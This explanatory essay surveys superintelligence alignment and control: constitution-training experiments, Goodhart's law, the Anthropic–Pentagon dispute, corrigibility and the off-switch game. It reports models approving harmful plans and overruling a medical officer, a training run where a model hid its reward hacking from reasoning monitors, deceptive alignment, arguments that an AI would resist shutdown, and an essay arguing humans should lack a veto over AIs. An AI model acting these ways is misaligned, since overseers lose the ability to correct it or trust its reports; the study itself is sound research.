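The virtuous models did not reliably act virtuously either. The Mistral-Large version approved most of the harmful plans. In 48.3% of runs, the Qwen version released a drug that the company's chief medical officer wanted to delay for a safety study.

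### What these models can show about superintelligence

None of these models could take over anything. Del Pinal and colleagues measured dispositions that would be dangerous in a far more capable system, and their percentages don't measure how likely a takeover is. Training on a few thousand examples may change how a model talks more than it changes the model's goals. A superintelligence might also recognise a test and adjust its behaviour, and its makers would probably train it by methods that don't exist yet.

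The experiments are better evidence about how training carries over from one situation to another. In the training answers for both constitutions, the AI refuses to explain how to steal a wallet, but the virtuous AI cites its own integrity and the subordinate AI cites its duty to serve society. Small models trained only on ordinary safety requests like this one still differed on the statements about power. Of the virtuous model's answers, 48.8% were risky, compared with 21.8% of the subordinate model's. The reasons developers give an AI for behaving well may therefore affect what it does in situations they never trained it on.

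The experiments don't show that the tradeoff is unavoidable. A good civil servant refuses an unlawful order but leaves when she is dismissed, and an AI might learn to do the same. In the small model, more generic training kept harmful answers at 3.8% while risky answers stayed near 37%, a better combination than virtuous training achieved. Del Pinal and colleagues didn't try the generic constitution on the larger models.

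They also don't predict that a virtuous superintelligence would hurt people. It might let them flourish, but whether they did "would not be entirely up to us".

### Handing decisions to AIs that reflect on morality

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026) argues that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. Matthew Adelstein wrote the essay under the pen name Bentham's Bulldog while he was a visiting scholar at Forethought.

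He expects AIs to become more virtuous than people, much better at reasoning, and fast enough to keep up with a world that superintelligence is changing. Nearly every past society committed terrible wrongs that it regarded as normal, and he thinks it would be suspicious if ours were an exception. He suggests that we may be neglecting the suffering of wild animals and might one day mistreat enormous numbers of conscious digital minds.

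He uses "reflective" to mean that the AIs would change their values in response to good moral arguments. They would follow any objective moral truths they found. If there were none, they would act on a compromise among the views people would hold after careful reflection, weighting each view by its support.

He doesn't think having AIs advise human rulers would be enough, because people tend to ignore moral advice that is strange or requires sacrifice. He also opposes giving humans a veto over the AIs' decisions, which he compares to letting a beginner overrule the chess champion Magnus Carlsen.

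Bentham's Bulldog sets strict conditions for the handover. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should be excellent philosophers with stable preferences and no wish to lock in their current values, and they should already have proved themselves on less important work, such as running a company. He thinks today's models are too incoherent to qualify. As a compromise, people could keep control of the solar system while AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe.

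The comparison with chess leaves out people's disagreement about what a good society is, whereas Carlsen and the beginner agree on what counts as winning. It also leaves out that many people want a say in their society even if they choose badly. Bentham's Bulldog suspects that democracy is valuable mainly for the decisions it produces, but anyone who accepts Pettit's account of domination will reject that view, however wise the AIs are.

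The conditions would also be hard to check. He suggests asking professional philosophers whether the AIs surpass them, but philosophers disagree about the questions the AIs would have to settle. An AI that was persuasive but wrong might impress them just as much as one that was right. He would then ask the AIs whether their conclusions were objectively true, which helps only if people already have good grounds to trust the AIs.

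A reader commenting on the essay at Forethought argued that companies and states can rewrite an AI's mind in a way that nobody can rewrite a person's, so whoever controlled the AIs could capture every institution at once. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs under such control presumably wouldn't be virtuous. The reader answered that their owners could make them virtuous to win people's trust, then change them after the handover.

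The essay proposes that governments could require leading models from several companies to agree on a plan, while independent investigators looked for collusion. That would make it harder for one company to seize power, but models that had learned from much the same text could share the same mistakes. The essay also calls for a legal process for taking power back if the handover comes early. Such a process would work against superintelligent AIs only if they chose to respect it.

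### Obedience to the law, or to many people

An AI that obeys its controllers unless they order something illegal would fall between the slave and the sage. If the defeated president told it to stop the count, it would refuse, as his officials might have done. It wouldn't need moral views of its own, and people could change its limits by changing the law.

But laws are often vague, and someone has to interpret them. If the AI interprets them, it gains some of the independence that this design was supposed to avoid. If the president's lawyers do, he can probably get the answer he wants. A ruler who controls the legislature can also make his orders legal before he gives them. Writing the limit down also doesn't guarantee that the AI will follow it. The subordinate constitution covered only lawful commands, yet models trained on it approved most of the plans in the safety test, many of them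 unlawful.

Several people could also share control of the AI. Suppose five people do, and each has a one in ten chance of trying to abuse it, independently of the others. If any of them can command it alone, there is a 41% chance that at least one will try. If all five must agree on a command, the chance that they will all try to abuse it is one in 100,000.

However, if each keyholder also has a one in ten chance of wrongly rejecting a good order, requiring unanimity will block 41% of good orders. A majority rule would block fewer good orders but let through more bad ones. The calculation assumes that the keyholders decide independently, which they wouldn't if the same president had appointed them all. The keys also wouldn't help if someone could copy the AI and retrain the copy to obey him alone.

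An AI could also refuse to take part in serious wrongs without resisting correction or shutdown, much like the civil servant who leaves when she is dismissed. Its refusal would stop a coup only if the president couldn't replace it with a more compliant AI. But if he couldn't replace it, its ability to refuse would give it considerable power. A single AI that did most of a country's work could bring down the government by refusing to work for it.

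### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the US government went to court over a much smaller version of this question. Anthropic let the US military use its model Claude, but its contracts prohibited using it for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to put a term allowing "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), he gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept the term, and the company refused the day before.

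On 3 March Hegseth determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its removal within 180 days. An internal memorandum cited Anthropic's refusal and its ability to alter the model. It also described an Anthropic executive questioning a contractor about Claude's use in a sensitive operation abroad. The Pentagon took this to mean that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

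The Pentagon had used two different statutes, so two courts heard the dispute. A judge in California temporarily blocked one designation in March, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reports, and the court set it aside in August. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one on 25 September.

The majority held that a company can be a supply-chain risk without any bad motive. It said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic said that it had no remote kill switch. The judges replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't keep using old versions.

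Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She read the statute as covering subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor's open enforcement of limits the government dislikes. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

Each side accused the other of having too much power. The Pentagon feared that a private company could change or withhold a system that soldiers relied on. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and complained that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Both fears are reasonable. Nobody elected Anthropic to set limits on the army, but if the law is the only limit, nothing protects people from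 uses that lawmakers never thought to forbid.

Morse (2026) argued on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case. In the meantime, the ruling gives developers a reason to build more obedient models. Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's terms and risking the same label. The Pentagon could look for another supplier, and Anthropic could sell to other customers. If there were only one superintelligence, neither side could find an alternative so easily, and a court could settle who should command it only if whoever already commanded it was willing to obey the court.

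## Why it is hard to state what a superintelligence should do

Even if a superintelligence would adopt any goal it was given, someone would still have to state that goal. Any goal people can write down or measure will probably leave out part of what they want, and a more capable system can do more damage to the part left out. A deeper problem is that a superintelligence may have to choose between things nobody has ever thought of, so people can hardly give it instructions about them.

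### Proxy goals and Goodhart's law

A proxy goal is something measurable that people train or tell an AI to maximise in place of what they want. According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good guide once people make it their target.

Suppose a hospital has £10 million to divide between cutting waiting times and caring for patients on the wards. It spends £*x* million on waiting times and £*y* million on care, so *x* + *y* = 10. Both have diminishing returns, and the true value of the spending is √*x* + √*y*. Because waiting times are easier to measure than good care, the managers tell an AI to maximise only √*x*.

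| *x* | *y* | Proxy (√*x*) | True value (√*x* + √*y*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first, the AI's goal serves the hospital well. Moving the first million adds 0.41 to the value of shorter waits and loses only 0.17 on the wards. Moving the last million adds 0.16 and loses 1. The true value peaks when *x* is 5 and falls below its starting point only after *x* passes 9. A weaker system that never got beyond 7 or 8 would look like a success, and the managers would have little reason to suspect that a stronger one with the same goal would leave patients worse off than before.

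*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this. In their model, people care about several features of the world and always want more of each, but the features compete for limited resources. The AI's goal includes only some of these features, and the AI pursues that goal as far as it can. If the world settles into a final state, every feature the goal left out has fallen to its minimum.

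That might still be tolerable if the feature left out can't fall far. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under two conditions, there is no limit to how badly off people can end up, whichever features the designers put in the goal. First, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, some feature left out of the goal must be able to fall low enough. The first condition holds if the benefit from an extra unit of each feature shrinks towards zero, the features' values and costs simply add up, and an extra unit always costs at least some fixed amount. In the hospital, spending on the wards can't go below zero, so the loss stops at 3.16. The loss could be much larger if neglected wards started spreading infections.

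The proof assumes a system that optimises without limit, which no existing AI does. But Clark cites an experiment by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) that found the same pattern in training. Developers often train a chatbot to score well with a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people would prefer. As training went on, the reward model's score kept rising, while the score from a second program, which stood in for human judges, peaked and then fell. Because a program replaced the human judges, the experiment can't show how soon real users would notice the decline.

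A goal can also go wrong by rewarding an intermediate step. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that can either stay at a useful intermediate stage or go on to the real goal. Reaching the real goal gives a large reward, *M*, but the agent then gets little reward for a very long time. If the designers also attach a small reward to the intermediate stage, the agent can average *M*/20 by staying there, which is more than it would get by finishing, so it never goes on to the real goal.

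Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. One is to forbid the AI to change anything its goal doesn't mention. But the hospital has already spent its whole budget, so an AI that had to leave the wards unchanged couldn't shorten waiting times. The AI would also need to know everything people care about, and if the managers could list all of that, they could have put it in the goal.

The other remedy is to keep revising the goal. When *x* reaches 5, the managers notice that the wards now need the money just as much, and change the instruction. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can keep gaining in this way if the AI wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react. If the AI might waste something, the only way to rule out a loss is to switch it off at once. A superintelligence would probably not be slow, and the managers would have to understand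 what it had done to the hospital before they could correct it.

Designers could also limit how hard the AI pursues its goal, an approach that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces through several earlier papers. An AI that always stopped at 5 would be ideal, but the managers could choose 5 only if they knew the true value, and then they wouldn't need a proxy.

### When a penalty fell on a model's reasoning

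AI models now often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score through a shortcut its makers didn't want. For example, a model told to repair a program might alter the tests so that the broken program passes. In 2026, Google found that in one small training run, which wasn't part of any product, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts had accidentally applied to the written reasoning too.

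Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words to do with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs in the solutions accurately reflect how often the model took shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned.

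Google wanted the model to take fewer shortcuts, but the penalty also depended on what the model wrote about them. If a model writes down whatever it is about to do, fewer mentions of shortcuts mean fewer shortcuts. In this run, training changed what the model wrote without improving its behaviour. This is more troubling than the hospital's mistake, because developers would have relied on the reasoning to spot the problem, and anyone who read only the reasoning would have thought the model had improved. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

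In a comparable run, after Google hid the reasoning from the grading, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop talking about hacking. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra shortcuts, since training for high scores alone can encourage those. Penalties that don't target shortcuts can also have this kind of effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes models trained with a common penalty for drifting too far from their original behaviour. They learned to cheat while their reasoning described an honest attempt at the task.

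Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, covers a report that the latest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. This is encouraging if the tests would catch a model that had learned to hide its cheating. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, argues that when breaking a safety rule earns more reward than following it, even after penalties, training can lead an AI to treat the rule as an obstacle rather than as evidence of what its makers meant.

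### Seven ways to align humans with ants

In all these cases, people can see afterwards what they should have asked for. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer thinks that with a superintelligence, we might not be able to see this even afterwards. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, he argues that it would have options no human could have dreamed of, and that our concepts would fit them badly. Nobody can give an example of such an option, because anyone who could describe it would have thought of it. So Conitzer imagines that ants had somehow aligned humans with the ants' interests, and writes short memoirs by those humans.

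He assumes that the alignment works. The humans do what the ants want in the ants' own terms, and not what we might think is good for ants. Each memoir corresponds to a way of aligning AI:

1. The humans build bridges for their colonies and spear anteaters. They are like an AI that does the tasks people give it and never looks beyond them. When ants start dying in large numbers, the humans know nothing about disease and carry on building bridges.
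2. The humans feel deep satisfaction when they kill an anteater near a colony. They cover much of the land with anteater farms and drop the animals beside colonies so that they can spear them. Sometimes an anteater eats a good many ants first. This is an AI that maximises a reward, and the ants would have been better off with no humans at all.
3. The humans may study the world in their spare time, but they still help the ants only in the old ways. They identify a deadly fungus and do nothing about it. An AI might turn out like this if it learned by copying demonstrations, or if its makers forbade it to act on theories that people can't understand.
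4. The humans may only pass on information, like an AI that does nothing but answer questions. (Conitzer mentions "Scientist AI", a detailed proposal of this type by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.) They manage to tell the ants where food and predators are, but they can't explain infection.
5. The humans may act on everything they know, but only in ways that the ants would recognise. They lead infected ants away from the colony. They may not make an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse. An AI that could take only familiar kinds of action would have the same trouble.
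6. The Ant Hill is sacred, and the humans may do anything that leaves it as it is. They fill other planets with laboratories devoted to the ants' safety. This is an AI with a few protected values and a free hand otherwise. The ants might have liked to live on other planets too, but that would have meant slightly different ant hills.
7. A council of humans tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some ants on voyages at close to the speed of light, so that they can watch other colonies develop quickly. This resembles an AI that is unsure what people want and tries to infer it from their behaviour.

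Conitzer objects that the council's question may have no meaning. The ants would have to be very different to have an opinion about relativity. The council might give up on the question and maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, but then it would be following its own idea of what is good for ants.

The arrangements that limit the humans to what the ants can understand waste most of what humans could do for them. The others let the humans do far more but leave the ants little say in what happens. Conitzer finds no arrangement that avoids both problems, though he admits he may have missed one.

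Of these failures, only the anteater farms leave the ants worse off than if humans had never existed. The humans who answer questions or lead away the infected are useful, though much less than they could be, and Conitzer concedes that we might settle for something like that. A superintelligence that could act only in ways people understand might still cure a lot of diseases. But its makers would have to accept leaving most of its ability unused, and resist the temptation to lift the restriction whenever something went wrong that an unrestricted system could have prevented.

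One could also object that the ants should have stated their goal and left the means to the humans. They could want their colonies to survive without having the concept of an antifungal drug. If they had asked for that, the humans could have made the drug. People often make requests this way, as when they ask a surgeon to save a life without knowing how she will do it.

Stating an end and leaving the method to someone else works with surgeons because their methods are limited and they share most of our other wishes. The ants also stated an end they understood, killing anteaters, and it led to the anteater farms. The more ways there are to reach an end, the more likely we are to hate some of them, and the ants couldn't have ruled out farming because they didn't know it was possible. But some ends are safer to state than others. "Keep the colonies alive" would have served the ants better than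 "kill anteaters", although humans might have done it by keeping the colonies in jars.

### Whether the problem takes all of philosophy

Conitzer suggests that aligning such a superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that to do it really well, people would have to be able to resolve all the problems of philosophy, or at least all the well-posed ones. He borrows "complete" from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a solution to it would yield solutions to all the others.

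His main example is moral realism, the view that there are facts about right and wrong which don't depend on what anyone thinks. If moral realism is true, a superintelligence is more likely than we are to discover those facts. It might then be inclined to act on them, or need only a little prompting from its makers to do so. People could give it vague instructions, because there would be right answers for it to fill in. If moral realism is false, there are no such facts to discover, and the AI might fill gaps in its instructions with anything, including something like the anteater farms.

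Even if moral realism is true, the moral facts might not favour humans. Conitzer asks whether we would go along with it if the right thing were to let humanity gradually die out and fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. Anyone who would refuse wants the AI to look after human beings whether or not morality requires it, so they would still have to state that goal.

The word "complete" is stronger than Conitzer's argument supports. He shows that the answers to a few philosophical questions matter for alignment, and says it isn't hard to connect others, but it doesn't follow that every question has to be answered. People raise children and write constitutions without settling whether moral realism is true, sometimes with good results. But parents and legislators get many chances to correct themselves, and the people they affect can complain in a language everyone understands.

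Conitzer doesn't think the problem is hopeless. When computer scientists find that a problem is complete for a hard complexity class, they usually stop looking for a fast method that always works and look for one that does reasonably well in practice. He thinks people might take a similar approach to superintelligence, perhaps with help from AI that is advanced but not superhuman, or by taking a long time to reflect, if they can avoid a race.

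### Milder kinds of AI, and people who can learn

Conitzer's argument is about an AI that is to us roughly as we are to ants. He suspects that many alignment researchers really have something milder in mind, and lists what it might be:

- An AI that is smarter than us at everything, but not by much. A talented person who studied one subject for a lifetime could almost keep up with it in that subject.
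- An AI that is vastly better than us at some things and worse at others. It might design an organism that killed everyone, yet be unable to keep itself running for a year.
- An AI that imitates people very well, with a shallow understanding, and is dangerous because of its speed and scale.
- An AI that isn't superintelligent but could build one that is.
- An AI that far surpasses us intellectually but has no access to what it is like to be human.

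The argument is much weaker for the first three. People can say "don't release an organism that kills everyone" without any new concepts, and the hard part is getting the AI to comply. People can also tell the fourth not to build a superintelligence. But if they ask it to build an aligned one, it will know little more than they do about what a superintelligence would see. People know something that the last kind of AI doesn't, and they might be able to keep supplying that knowledge.

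The usual definition of superintelligence doesn't specify how far it would surpass people. It covers Conitzer's kind, and also the first kind on the list if the lead is large enough to count as great. His argument may therefore not apply to the first superintelligence anyone builds, though it might apply to one built soon afterwards if an intelligence explosion followed.

The systems of late 2026 look most like the second kind, and one of their achievements suggests a limit to the argument. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician, found with Claude in November is far too long for anyone to read and understand. But people didn't need to understand it, because they had stated exactly what they wanted proved and a program could check that the proof was correct. This wouldn't work for a goal like making a country a better place to live, because no program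 can check whether that has happened.

Perhaps the most natural reply to Conitzer is that people aren't ants. No explanation could teach an ant what an infection is, but people have language, writing and mathematics, and children now learn things at school that no one knew 400 years ago. A superintelligence could explain its options to us, and we could then decide.

Conitzer finds this more plausible than the idea that human intelligence is already close to the maximum. But he points out that, leaving aside brain enhancement, it requires that nothing important be permanently beyond our understanding, and he doesn't see how anyone could be confident of that. As evidence, he cites quantum physics, which people still don't understand intuitively after a century.

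That example is weaker than it looks, because engineers use quantum physics to build lasers and computer chips, and the rest of us have no trouble saying what we want from them. To choose, people need to understand how an option would affect the things they care about, which is often much easier than understanding how it works. A patient can decide about an operation without knowing any biochemistry. Conitzer needs cases in which we can't understand the effects themselves, just as the ants can't understand the effects of their voyage near the speed of light, and by the nature of his argument he can't give one.

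But people who are able to learn what they need to know may not have time to. Suppose a committee needs a month to understand each decision properly and the AI has 1,000 to make in a year. The committee can properly understand only twelve of them. For the other 988, it must rely on the AI's summaries, which give the AI a good deal of influence over the answer because it chooses what to leave out. Learning can also change people. Someone who spent 20 years studying before she could understand an option might no longer want what she wanted when she began.

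### What people would want if they knew more

Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would do what people would want if they knew more, wherever those wishes agreed. Leaving aside whose wishes should count, people would then not have to state their goals.

Yudkowsky came to it partly because he thought any list of principles would fail. People have hundreds of drives. If the makers of an AI wrote down ten and it adopted them perfectly, it would still disregard the rest, and might sacrifice people's liberty to keep them safe. The hospital made the same mistake with a shorter list. A list would also preserve the errors of whoever wrote it. Arbital's example is that the ancient Greeks might have asked a superintelligence for glorious deaths in battle.

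People who disagree about values might still agree on the procedure. Arbital compares them to two honest scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron. Neither wants an AI programmed with the other's number or with the average of the two, but both can accept that the AI should determine the mass scientifically.

The comparison assumes there is something to find out. An electron has a mass, but there may be no fact about what a person would want after learning a great deal more. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, a hunter-gatherer from an island where nobody has heard of AI, and asks what Fred would want an AI's code to look like. Fred would need years of education before he could answer. Yudkowsky accepts that slightly different events would probably lead the educated Fred to write a different AI. One Fred might happen to read the utilitarians first and another might join a monastery, and each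 would think the other had gone wrong.

*On the limits of idealized values* raises this problem of indeterminacy for the general view that you should value whatever an ideal version of you would value. It also raises a problem of circularity, because somebody has to decide which changes count as improvements, for instance whether the ideal Fred is calmer or more passionate, and that is already a judgement about values. Finally, it objects to waiting passively to discover what you would want instead of deciding what sort of person to become.

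Even one fully informed person may be unable to rank all her options. She may be unable to choose between becoming a violinist and becoming a carpenter, and still be unable to choose if the carpenter's pay rises by £100. If she had been indifferent, the extra £100 would have led her to choose carpentry. Many writers on AI have assumed that rational people must be able to rank all their options, because otherwise others could exploit them through a series of trades that left them worse off. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) disputes this and cites Petersen (2023), who gives a rule for making choices that protects people with incomplete preferences from such exploitation. More knowledge might therefore never enable her to rank the two careers, and an AI that ranked them for her would be making the choice itself.

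Yudkowsky anticipated much of this. He wanted the AI to measure "spread", which is how unpredictable someone's extrapolated wishes are, and "muddle", which is how far they contradict themselves. If you would want a banana only as long as you didn't have one, your wish is muddled. A strong, clear wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one of 60%. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave their options open. If the wishes are too chaotic, a young AI should leave the question pending and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess.

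So the proposal doesn't need an answer to everything. In Arbital's example, the AI should stop a machine from turning people into paperclips, because nearly everyone would want that, but it shouldn't intervene over pizza toppings, because people would go on disagreeing about them. Someone who prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms and mushrooms to onions has no consistent preference to follow, but the AI can still help them by making sure the pizza isn't poisonous.

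This answer is good for paperclips and pizza but less satisfying for questions such as whether people should alter their own minds, or how many people there should be. People's wishes may well diverge on these questions, and doing nothing is also a choice with enormous effects. The result would then depend on how the programmers had defined agreement. Yudkowsky left open whether different reasonable starting definitions would all lead to the same outcome or to several.

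If a definition found no agreement even on the paperclips, Arbital recommends treating the definition as flawed and rethinking it. But it warns against making a dozen attempts, because the one that passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were hidden. This is another example of Goodhart's law, because programmers who kept adjusting the definition until they liked the answer would be selecting for what looked good to them, which is only a proxy for what humanity would want.

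Others reject the search for a single answer. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) doubts that it is useful to think of humanity as having a hidden goal that AI must help it find. *Positive Alignment* (2026) aims for many people and systems to pursue different goals, without assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) proposes a minimum standard of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, arguing that almost any goal needs these to succeed. An AI that followed extrapolated wishes might deceive us out of kindness if it concluded that wiser people would approve, but an AI that met the minimum standard would not.

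Such a standard is easier to state and to check than humanity's final wishes. But it mostly limits how an AI may act, so somebody still has to say what the AI should aim for. Honesty also protects people only if they can understand what they are told. If the humans with the anteater farms had told the ants everything, it would not have helped, because the ants could not have understood it.

Extrapolation seems to work best when people have a clear wish and don't know how to achieve it. An AI that asked what the ants would want if they knew more would surely make the antifungal drug. It could hardly get a definite answer about the voyage, because nothing the ants now want bears on it, and under Yudkowsky's cautious version of the proposal it probably wouldn't send them. Arbital also calls the proposal far too difficult for a first attempt, and recommends starting with an AI that carries out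 limited tasks. That AI would be something like the humans who built bridges and speared anteaters, and its makers would have to hope that no threat like the fungus arrived while they worked on a better AI.

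## Why a superintelligence would be hard to steer and correct

Even if people settled on a goal worth giving to a superintelligence, they would still have to get it to adopt that goal. This is hard because training shapes what an AI does without revealing why it does it. They would also want to be able to correct the superintelligence if it adopted some other goal, but an AI with almost any goal has some reason to prevent that.

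### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Developers train a modern AI by scoring what it does and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. They don't write a goal into it. The scores measure how the AI behaved in the situations they tried, but not why it behaved that way, and usually several different goals would have led to the same behaviour.

Suppose a company trains AI systems to run clinics and scores them, quite accurately, on how well their patients do. One system comes to care about the patients, another cares about getting high scores, and a third wants to run as many clinics as possible and has worked out that looking after its patients will get it more clinics. All three treat patients well, so they get the same score. The differences appear only later, for instance when the second system finds that it can falsify the records, or when the third has so many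 clinics that nobody can take them away.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes some simple real cases. An agent that learned to open chests with keys also came to value the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Another agent, trained where trees were abundant, learned to chop them down as fast as it could, and in new surroundings it destroyed the forest. The chest game rewarded the right thing, so the agent's failure there did not come from a badly stated goal.

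More varied tests would help. A level with many keys and few chests exposes the key collector. But tests are less useful when the AI can recognise them. Rost explains that researchers use the term "deceptive alignment" for a model that appears aligned during evaluation but pursues different goals in use. The expansionist would behave perfectly in every test it recognised. Developers might discover its goals by looking inside the system, but even Thorstad, who doubts the case for catastrophe, says that current systems remain difficult to interpret.

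None of this makes a bad goal likely, since the system that cares about its patients fits the evidence too. People often judge one another's motives correctly from behaviour, but they can rely on other people having minds much like their own.

### From having a goal to resisting shutdown

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals would all find power, resources and survival useful. As Stuart Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. Keeping the same goal is useful for a similar reason. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives the standard example of an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible. If someone changed its goal to having as few as possible, there would probably be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

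The argument that an AI would resist shutdown can be set out in steps:

1. The AI has goals that reach beyond the task in hand, and it does whatever it expects to advance them most.
2. It would achieve less of almost any such goal if people switched it off or gave it a different one.
3. It understands this and has some way to make it less likely.
4. Nothing else it cares about outweighs the advantage of doing so.
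5. So it will try to stop people from switching it off or correcting it.

The argument can apply even to an AI devoted to human welfare, as Clark argued about the unused veto. It doesn't depend on the AI fearing death or disliking people.

An AI could resist correction just by arguing, or by making itself too useful to switch off. Its resistance would be a disaster only if the AI was strong enough to win and had goals that were bad for people.

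### When an AI does better by deferring

Step 2 has an important exception, which *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out mathematically. In the game, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a human, where *U* may be negative. The robot wants whatever is best for the human but doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action to the human and wait. The human knows *U*, so she lets the robot go ahead if *U* is positive and switches it off if *U* is negative.

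If the robot acts at once, it can expect E[*U*], the average of *U* over everything it thinks possible. The better of acting and switching itself off is therefore worth max(E[*U*], 0). If the robot waits, the human picks the better result whatever *U* turns out to be, so the robot can expect E[max(*U*, 0)]. Now max(*U*, 0) is never smaller than *U* and never smaller than 0, so its average can't be smaller than either E[*U*] or 0:

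E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Suppose the robot assigns probability 0.6 to *U* being +10 and 0.4 to *U* being −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the robot in the bad cases. So the robot gains 4 by leaving its off switch alone, without being programmed to obey. It has no reason to switch itself off either. Earlier researchers cited by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off.

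The gain depends on the robot's doubt. If it is certain that *U* is +10, acting and waiting are both worth 10, and any chance that the human will press the switch by mistake makes waiting worse. Human error matters when the robot is unsure, too. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whatever *U* is, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e* in the example, which falls to 2 when *e* is 0.4. As the robot becomes more confident, it can tolerate fewer mistakes:

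| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Human error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, the robot should wait only if the human is wrong less often than the robot would be. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues find the same pattern with a model more favorable to the human, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They add that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

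On most subjects, a superintelligence might reasonably regard our judgment the way we regard a toddler's. At least at first, we would know more than it did about what we want. But it would learn this by watching us, and as it became more certain, it would have less reason to defer to us.

The result also assumes that the robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, which training can't guarantee. The score-seeking system may be very unsure what its patients want, but it has no reason to ask them if its only goal is a high score. An AI is "corrigible" if it cooperates when people correct it or shut it down, despite having incentives to resist. According to Rost, whether a system capable enough to resist could be corrigible is an open research question.

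### Control in name only

The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who opposes building superintelligence, argues in *Control Inversion* that people couldn't meaningfully control one even if it didn't resist. By meaningful control he means the ability to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

He imagines a chief executive who experiences time at a fiftieth of the rate her staff do. During one of her working days, they do fifty days of work, or about ten working weeks. If she thinks about a question for an hour, whoever asked it waits more than a working week for the answer. If she takes a fortnight's holiday, nearly two years pass at the company before she returns. Even if her staff are entirely loyal, they will have to make almost every decision without her.

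Aguirre says a superintelligence would differ from its overseers in the complexity of what it does and the depth of its thinking, as well as in speed. The executive could at least follow her staff's reasoning if they slowed down, but Conitzer's ants wouldn't have understood any better at a slower pace.

Emergency shutdown seems the easiest of the five abilities to keep, since people can cut a machine's power without understanding the machine, though they still have to know when to do it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that kill switches and rollbacks might not work well even for AI agents that are less capable than a superintelligence. Such agents can act at superhuman speed and scale, often through subagents that interact with one another, and some of their actions can't be undone.

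The executive could take back control by requiring her signature on everything the staff do, but the company would then work at about her pace. People could run a superintelligence this way, but they would give up most of its speed, and their competitors would be tempted to skip the approvals. Aguirre counts this competitive pressure as a separate obstacle to control. He allows that a controlled superintelligence might be technically possible, through systems whose safety people can formally verify and whose abilities they extend gradually, but he thinks this would require reversing nearly all of today's priorities and practices.

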